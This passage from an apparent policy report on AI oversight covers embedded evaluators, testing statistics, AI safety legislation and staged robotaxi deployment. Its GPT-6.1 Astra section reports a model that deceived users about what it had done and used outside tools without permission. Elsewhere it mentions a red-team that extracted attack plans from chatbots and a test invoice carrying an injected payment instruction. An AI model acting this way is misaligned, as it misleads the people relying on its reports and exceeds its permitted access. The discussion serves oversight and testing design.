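Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The criticism about independence is harder to judge. Social ties could soften a report without anyone noticing, yet METR has disagreed with Anthropic in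 public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore couldn't raise a concern about the company without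 its knowledge. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A six-week pilot with limited access is better than no access. But embedded evaluators are best placed to study internal-only models, and they are banned from publishing results about them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a report limited to released models could leave out a similar incident.

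### Legitimate secrets

Some information is dangerous to publish. In early December 2026, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

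The argument for withholding the details is strong, because anyone who learns of a weakness can exploit it until every affected bank and hospital has replaced its software, which can take years. The argument for stopping the research is weaker. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The agency protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unrepaired, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone.

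Commercial secrets deserve less deference than information that could help malicious actors, though companies tend to present the two together. Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, while other parts, such as details of computing and training, are commercially sensitive. A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information, which was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

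If rapid AI progress is dangerous, a company has a safety reason as well as a business reason to withhold information that would help rivals speed up. But a committee that sees none of that information can't tell how much each reason influenced the company's decision.

The usual solution is to use cleared reviewers. The committee, not the company, would choose two or three specialists with no financial stake in the answer. They would read the full evidence in a secure room and then answer a few questions the committee had written beforehand: whether the evidence supports the published conclusion, whether anything was redacted merely because it was embarrassing, and whether anything needs action now. The company could check their answers for secrets but couldn't alter a conclusion, and a reviewer who disagreed with the others could say so in public. For the cryptographic findings, reviewers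 could tell hospitals and councils which products to replace and by what date, without explaining how to attack those products.

METR's work at Anthropic resembles this, except that Anthropic chose the reviewer and decides on the redactions. Even under better rules, the public would be trusting people whose reasoning it can't follow. Setting a date for releasing the details would help, because reviewers are likely to be more careful if they know others will eventually check their work.

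### Questions for a developer

A lay committee can learn a lot from questions that need no technical knowledge. It should send them in writing at least two weeks before the hearing and ask for a named person to sign the answers.

| Question | Sign of an evasive answer |
|---|---|
| Which records, accounts and controls can the system reach, and what can it do without a person's approval? | A description of what it is "designed" to do |
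| How often do people step in to help it, and who employs them? | "Fully autonomous", with no figure |
| What were the last ten things it did that it shouldn't have done? | "No serious incidents" |
| Did you test the same version that we would be using? | Results for an earlier model or a different product |
| How does its behaviour in tests compare with its behaviour in real use? | Test scores alone |
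| Who outside the company has examined it, who paid them, and what access did you refuse? | A list of well-known partners |
| What did you remove from their report, and does the conclusion still stand without it? | "Confidential", with no reason for each removal |
| What did you change because of what they found? | Praise for the evaluators |
| What result would make you switch it off, and who would decide? | "Safety is our top priority" |

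The question about human help matters because systems sold as autonomous often rely on unseen workers to correct them, as Medsker and Virmani point out. Waymo has counted how often its remote staff help its cars in California, which shows that a company can produce such a figure. The question about outside examiners' influence comes from a warning in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions.

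"We don't know" is not an evasive answer if the developer explains how it could find out and by when. A spotless record deserves more suspicion. A company that reports no near misses after a year of operation either has built an extraordinary system or is not recording them, and the committee can often find out which by asking to see a blank copy of the company's incident form. If the company withholds an answer as confidential, the committee can offer to have an engineer it chooses review the answer and report only whether it is satisfactory. If the company refuses that offer, the committee has good reason to postpone the vote.

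## Testing systems before release

Testing a system before release checks whether what the developer believes about it, as stated in its written answers, is true of the version that will be released. A failure at this stage delays the release, while the same failure after launch may injure a member of the public or cause them to lose a payment.

Suppose a city's finance department wants an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. At a demonstration, the vendor picks ten tidy invoices and the agent pays them all correctly. The department has learned almost nothing, because nobody said beforehand what would count as a failure.

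### A check in seven steps

The vendor starts by making a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as "this version sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments to the wrong account," rather than a vague one like "highly accurate." If the department's clerks misdirect 1 payment in 1,000, the vendor is claiming that its agent does better than they do.

The department then writes down the conditions of use: which invoices the agent may process, in which languages and up to what amount, which accounts it can access, and whether a person approves the largest payments. The test result holds only under those conditions. For example, a test on typed invoices does not show that the agent can process handwritten ones.

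The third step is to build the test, ideally from the city's own past invoices and some that a fraudster might send, such as one with an instruction for the agent to use a new bank account. The agent works in a copy of the payment system that has no money and no outside connections. The vendor should not see the invoices in advance.

Next the city chooses a tester whose pay doesn't depend on the result. This could be the city's internal auditor or a neighbouring city that buys from a different vendor.

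The pass mark has to be set before the results are known, or somebody will be tempted to set it just below the system's score. The test rules should also limit retries. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a vendor who may try ten times has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The city then publishes the claim, the conditions, the version, the number of trials, every failure and every earlier attempt. It can keep the invoices private, partly to reuse them. Finally, the contract names the person who can refuse to switch the agent on and frees the city from paying if that person refuses, because otherwise the test would only be advisory.

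### What a run without failures proves

The claim determines how many test payments the city needs. If the agent's true failure rate is p, it gets any one payment right with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester normally rules out any failure rate so high that a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

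(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 payments without a mistake, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, which is just enough to support the vendor's claim.

This means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 payments without a mistake at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

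Each failure raises the limit, so the test has to be longer to support the same claim. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for road deaths.

| Failures during the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Payments needed to show fewer than 1 error in 1,000 | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 395 million |
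| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 | 645 million |

The rule fails if the trials aren't independent. If the 3,000 invoices come from only 30 suppliers, and the agent handles every invoice from the same supplier in the same way, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. A vendor can therefore advertise a very large number of tests even when most of them are repeats.

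Testing a system by sampling ordinary conversations can miss deliberate misuse. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO investigators posed as attackers and, in less than 12 hours each time, obtained usable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. A tester could read many thousands of ordinary conversations without finding anything similar. To test for deliberate misuse, it is more informative to hire skilled attackers and report how long they took and what help they needed.

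### 250 million miles

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, a company that wanted to show its cars were safer than that would have to drive them about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet that covers 12 million miles a year would need almost 21 years.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was below that of human drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety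 before the public began using the cars.

Waymo now drives over 33 million miles a quarter in California alone, so it could cover 250 million miles in under two years. It can drive that much only because it already has paying passengers. The company also has to say in advance which deaths count. If the test counted the three fatal collisions that had involved Waymos by August 2026, none of which was considered the Waymo's fault, it would need about 645 million miles.

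Regulators can get an answer sooner by testing for a more common harm, such as injury crashes. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so about 2 million miles without one would show that a fleet has a lower rate. A fleet can feasibly drive that far in tests with a person ready to take over, though someone has to judge which of that person's interventions prevented a crash.

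Requiring a perfect record can reject a good system, however. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles would have a 43% chance of failing a 2-million-mile test that allowed none. If the regulator instead required 4.2 million miles and allowed two injury crashes, the test would be just as likely to reject a bad fleet, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would pass 88% of the time. The longer test is fairer to companies with safe fleets, but it exposes more people to unsafe ones.

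A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. Self-driving cars could avoid thousands of minor bumps and still mishandle one rare situation at high speed. Simulations can test many such situations, provided the tester first checks that the simulator predicts what happens to real cars. Some uncertainty about the death rate will remain at release, whatever the company does.

### Why updates weaken old evidence

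A test result applies to the version tested. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, but its software changes along the way, so that each of ten versions drives 25 million miles. The full record supports a claim about the average death rate across the ten versions. For the newest version alone, the upper limit on the death rate is 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

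Discarding the other 225 million miles would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Engineers can replay old scenarios and check that the new version handles them at least as well. But anyone who relies on the old miles is assuming that the update didn't break anything the replay fails to cover, and the company should have to state and defend that assumption. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a provider to assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification".

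Software agents are easier to retest than cars, because the city can rerun 3,000 invoices overnight. But the city may not know when to retest, because the vendor may have built its agent on another company's model, and that company may replace the model without telling the city. The contract should therefore require the vendor to notify the city of any change to the underlying model and to keep the old version running until the new one passes the city's tests.

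### GPT-6.1 Astra

A new model can be more capable than its predecessors but less safe. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the release. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but internal tests found that it was more deceptive and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

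Either fault would be serious in the city's invoice agent. If the agent skipped a fraud check and reported that it had done one, the department would have no reason to review the invoice.

OpenAI shelved its newest AI model after it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The public learned of the decision from the Journal, whose story included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

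This case is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release it expected to profit from, but weak evidence that they usually do, because the news doesn't cover models that passed when they should have failed. OpenAI also took almost every step of the check itself, from writing the standard to judging the result and deciding what to tell people. If it had lowered the standard without saying so, outsiders might never have known.

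GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Anyone assessing it should ask whether it had to pass the same tests, at the same mark, as GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A company that holds back a model risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't, which is a reason to apply the same test to every company's models.

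### Laws and proposals compared

Voters in both parties support mandatory testing. The Program for Public Consultation found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured a government-run test for AI that makes important decisions about people. In September 2026, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Existing laws and proposals divide these responsibilities quite differently.

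| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who has to prove what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | In use; details secret | The federal government | Developers may decline to take part | Nobody under the framework, but officials have used export controls |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Outline only | Testers assigned by the government | The developer must show that it meets the standards | The federal government, in an emergency |
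| California recommendations | Not yet a bill | Auditors licensed by the state | The developer must show that it meets state standards | The state, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked; under revision | Evaluators who need no licence | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors | The developer must undergo a yearly audit | Nobody through the audit, which is not a condition of release |
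| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 | Usually the provider itself | The provider must show that it meets the rules before sale | National authorities, which can order a withdrawal |

The federal framework began with a June 2026 executive order that invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

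In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules. Without knowing the pass mark, the public can't conclude from a model's release that it passed, or tell whether a model was withdrawn because it failed a test or because of a quarrel with the government.

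The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put the federal role into law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November, while the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The outline includes civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and it would let states set stronger rules. According to Kornbluh, the assigned testers would check a model before its release or before broad use inside the company. Testing before internal use would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release.

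California's recommendations, written by the state's Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts, came out a day earlier. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for developers to have verified ways of shutting their models down. Kornbluh describes the state-licensed auditors as continuously overseeing the largest developers. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

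Some of the legal framework for this testing already exists. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 9 September. The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, puts the burden of proof on the government, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and says the department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic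 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

A court hearing would prevent a repeat of June, when officials forced a company to withdraw its products without having to justify the decision to a judge. But it is very hard to prove that a model would cause an imminent catastrophe when nobody outside the company has used it, particularly when the company holds most of the evidence. If the evidence is unclear, this rule favours release, whereas American regulators won't approve a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

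Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A yearly audit can show whether a developer keeps its promises, but it can't vet each model, since a developer may release several between audits.

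The EU's high-risk rules cover different systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a public benefit. The provider must complete an assessment before selling the system, but for most of these uses it may carry out the assessment itself. August notes that the duties to report serious incidents also start in December 2027. Separate rules already require makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

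### When the tester runs out of time

Policymakers also have to choose what happens if a review isn't finished by the deadline, though this choice is less visible. In June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. Under the framework, the government's testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A government could therefore end the check by understaffing the centre, without repealing any rules.

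The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would keep a system out of commerce until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If the testing body were understaffed, it would delay every developer, including careful ones.

Present funding makes delay a real risk. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four models a year, the centre could spend $500,000 on each review, with nothing left for other work. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits alone, according to The Next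 Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

A sensible compromise would let the tester extend the deadline once, for a stated reason. The tester would then have to approve the model, refuse it or ask a court for more time. Fees from developers could pay for enough staff, as fees from drug companies pay for much of the review of new drugs.

None of the federal bills is close to passing. A Senate draft reported in September would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that relies on independent verifiers, went to committee in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

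### Captured auditors and stale tests

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR the $400,000 of credits it used, and METR spent them on a model from the family that took part in the attack. METR may have had no better option, but a tester that depends on a developer for its tools also has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

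An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors chosen by the factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

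Deception in a frontier model is harder to measure than smoke, so a recheck would be harder too. Even so, the Gujarat result favours the SAFE AI Act's assigned testers over letting developers choose their own auditors. A licence alone would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act would add a yearly GAO report on whether the audit industry remains independent. That report might catch a decline in independence but wouldn't remove its cause.

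Public bodies could also do the testing. New York is setting up a state-backed centre at Binghamton University to study and test AI systems, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five laboratories to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Public testers would still need protection from political pressure, which can lead them to be lenient or to punish a company that has annoyed the government.

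Tests also become outdated. Their questions leak into training data, or models improve until all of them score near the top, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research. A law that names a particular test may soon require one that is no longer useful.

Legislators can avoid this by naming the body that sets the tests and the date by which it must revise them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The design resembles a plan that Kornbluh credits to Senator Mark Kelly. Kornbluh also suggests writing default rules into the law that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. A city has an easier task, because it can test its invoice agent on last month's invoices, which the vendor has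 never seen.

### Small firms and new competitors

A large company can spread the cost of testing over more customers than a small one can. An industry critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which set a penalty of $1 million per violation. A penalty that size could close a start-up but would matter little to Anthropic, which Kornbluh reports went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

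The usual reply to this objection is to exempt small developers. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, identified by their spending on research and development. The objection applies more strongly to California's recommendations, because their baseline standards would apply to all AI developers.

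Spending is a convenient but imperfect threshold. A small company could fall below it while selling a powerful model that someone else published, with the safeguards removed. A threshold based on what the system can do and what it can reach would cover that company and exempt a much larger one that makes a harmless product. It would also keep most tests cheap. A start-up whose agent suggests library books may need an afternoon of testing, while a company of any size whose agent moves public money should have to run the 3,000 payments.

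Critics also worry that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. For example, if a state required 250 million miles without a death before it allowed paying passengers, Waymo could perhaps qualify on its existing record but no newcomer could, so the rule would mainly guarantee Waymo a monopoly. A new company could complete an injury test of a few million miles, and the state can keep the permit provisional until there is better evidence about deaths.

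Secret criteria are worse for newcomers than demanding ones, because a company can't prepare for a test without knowing what it requires. Large developers may also be better placed to negotiate privately with officials. A published pass mark, fees that rise with revenue and a right to appeal a refusal would remove much of their advantage. A choice of testers would too, which is why one supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The Gujarat experiment suggests limiting that competition. Verifiers can compete for a place on the government's list, but the developer shouldn't choose which one tests its system.

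## Releasing in stages and watching what happens

A system can pass every test and still fail in a way that nobody thought to test. The city's invoice agent might handle 3,000 test invoices correctly and then encounter a new kind of fraud in its first week. Staged release limits the damage from such failures. The operator expands the deployment in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one, so early mistakes affect few people and the operator can still go back.

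### Limits and conditions

An operator can limit where a system works, how fast it moves, who uses it or what it has the power to do. A robotaxi company might begin with ten cars in one district, in daylight, at up to 35 miles an hour. For software agents, limits on powers usually matter most, because an agent that can only draft payments can't send money to the wrong account. A plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

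| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments, with a clerk approving each one | 3,000 drafts with no wrong account | Any use of records outside its role: switch it off and investigate |
| 2 | Pay known suppliers up to $1,000 | 3,000 payments with no wrong account, and a clean check of the access logs | Three wrong payments in a month: return to stage 1 |
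| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to $20,000 | A new decision by the council | Three wrong payments in a month, or one above $5,000: return to stage 2 |

The contract should set out, before launch, the conditions for moving back to an earlier stage. After launch, the vendor will want to treat each error as a one-off, the clerks may have moved to other jobs, and moving back would require whoever approved the launch to admit a mistake. A written condition doesn't remove these pressures, but anyone who wants to ignore it has to explain why.

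Staged release assumes that someone can withdraw the system, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's trained parameters. It also makes the first users and their neighbours bear the early risk for everyone else. A city can reduce that unfairness by starting on streets where a mistake would do the least harm and asking the residents beforehand.

### California's permit steps

Waymo went through California's stages slowly. It had been allowed to test with safety drivers since 2014, and in October 2018 it received the state's first permit to test without them, according to Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018). California DMV (2021) announced that Waymo and Cruise could charge the public for rides. In November 2025, the state expanded the permitted area to include the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern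 California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo began offering the public freeway rides the same month.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026, but a company must still test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for an ordinary car as 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the safety case must address at least 14 areas.

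Widening requires fresh approval. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, lists seven changes that a company may not make until the department has approved them:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher;
- a new area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- a new vehicle model;
- different days or hours.

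Each time the company applies to widen its deployment, it must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles in the conditions it wants to add. It must also give local authorities written notice of the roads, dates and hours, though they have no veto.

These mileages are low. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, which is 40 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove that far in California in less than four hours, on average. The mileage rule can screen out companies that have barely started, but the department still has to judge whether a car poses an "unreasonable risk", a phrase that Covington points out the rules don't define.

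Under the rules, the department can also restrict a fleet without stopping it entirely. It can reduce the fleet's size, area or hours, limit the types of road it uses, or require a person in the car. A local emergency official can send a message marking out an area, and the company must, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo returned to the freeways in late July, saying it had updated its software and made other improvements.

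The repair didn't fix the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

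On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The department must normally give 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit, but a finding of imminent hazard lets it act at once. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

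Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, where California has no authority, while it reviewed its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those markets as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets, which provides over half a million trips a week. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it also continued freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo has therefore returned to the first of California's three steps on freeways.

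To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The department has given no timetable. Under the rules, the department must lift the restriction if it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem.

The public learned of all this late. The restriction took effect on 11 November, but news organisations reported it on 17 November, the day the department emailed a statement to reporters. The rules require 30 days' public notice before the department approves a driverless service. When it restricts one, the company only has to notify the owners of the affected cars, and a robotaxi company may itself own its cars. The delay probably put nobody in California at risk, since the restriction was already in force there, but road crews and officials in Phoenix had reason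 to know sooner. The department could publish such orders on the day it issues them.

Waymo has a low rate of serious crashes. Human drivers also enter work zones and kill people there, and the department has not said how Waymo's rate of incursions compares with theirs. These are strong reasons not to ban the whole service, but weaker reasons not to ban it from one type of road. Most of the evidence for Waymo's good record comes from ordinary streets, and a car that misreads a closure at freeway speed could kill several workers at once. It is more worrying that the July repair failed and that this was discovered only through another incursion.

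A numerical condition for Waymo's return to freeways would help. If test cars with a specialist aboard passed 3,000 freeway work zones without entering one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even that rate could be too high, because a fleet that passes 10,000 work zones a month might drive into ten. The department would have to choose a rate based on the fleet's size, and could then reopen the freeways one at a time.

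### Choosing an alarm

The DMV used its judgement in November because its deployment rules don't say how many incursions should lead to a restriction. A regulator can also set an alarm in advance, but it is hard to decide how sensitive to make it.

Suppose a regulator expects two minor incidents a month from a fleet, such as a car stopping in a live lane. Some months will have none and others four, even if nothing about the cars has changed. If the incidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate of λ a month, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k incidents in a month:

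P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With an average of two incidents a month (λ = 2), the chances of zero, one, two, three, four and five incidents in a month are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These total 98.3%, leaving about 1.7% for six or more, so an alarm set at six would go off by chance in about one month in 60. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.9834¹², or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

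With a higher setting, the regulator gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The last two columns show the average wait for an alarm if the fleet's true rate rose to four or six a month.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarm in a given month | False alarm within a year | Average wait if the rate doubles | Average wait if the rate trebles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 14.3% | 84% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
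| 5 | 5.3% | 48% | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 | 1.7% | 18% | 4.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 7 | 0.5% | 5% | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| 8 | 0.1% | 1% | 20 months | 3.9 months |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If the company only has to explain itself in writing within a week, a false alarm does little harm, and a threshold of four incidents is sensible. If half the fleet is taken off the road, every false alarm disrupts service for passengers, and seven may be better. A regulator can use both. Counting over a longer period also helps detect modest increases in the incident rate. When six incidents are expected each quarter, an alarm set at 12 has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in a year and would detect a doubled rate in just over half of all quarters.

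The formula assumes that incidents are independent. The three Waymos on Route 101 probably made the same mistake for the same reason, so the regulator has to decide beforehand whether such an event counts as one incident or three. The expected number must also grow with the fleet. If the fleet doubles and the alarm stays at six, it will go off in about one month in five even though the cars are as safe as before, and a company could then correctly say that the alarm is meaningless.

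Some events are too serious to judge by how often they happen. A robotaxi driving among road workers should trigger an immediate investigation the first time, even if there were few other incidents that month.

### Who has to report what

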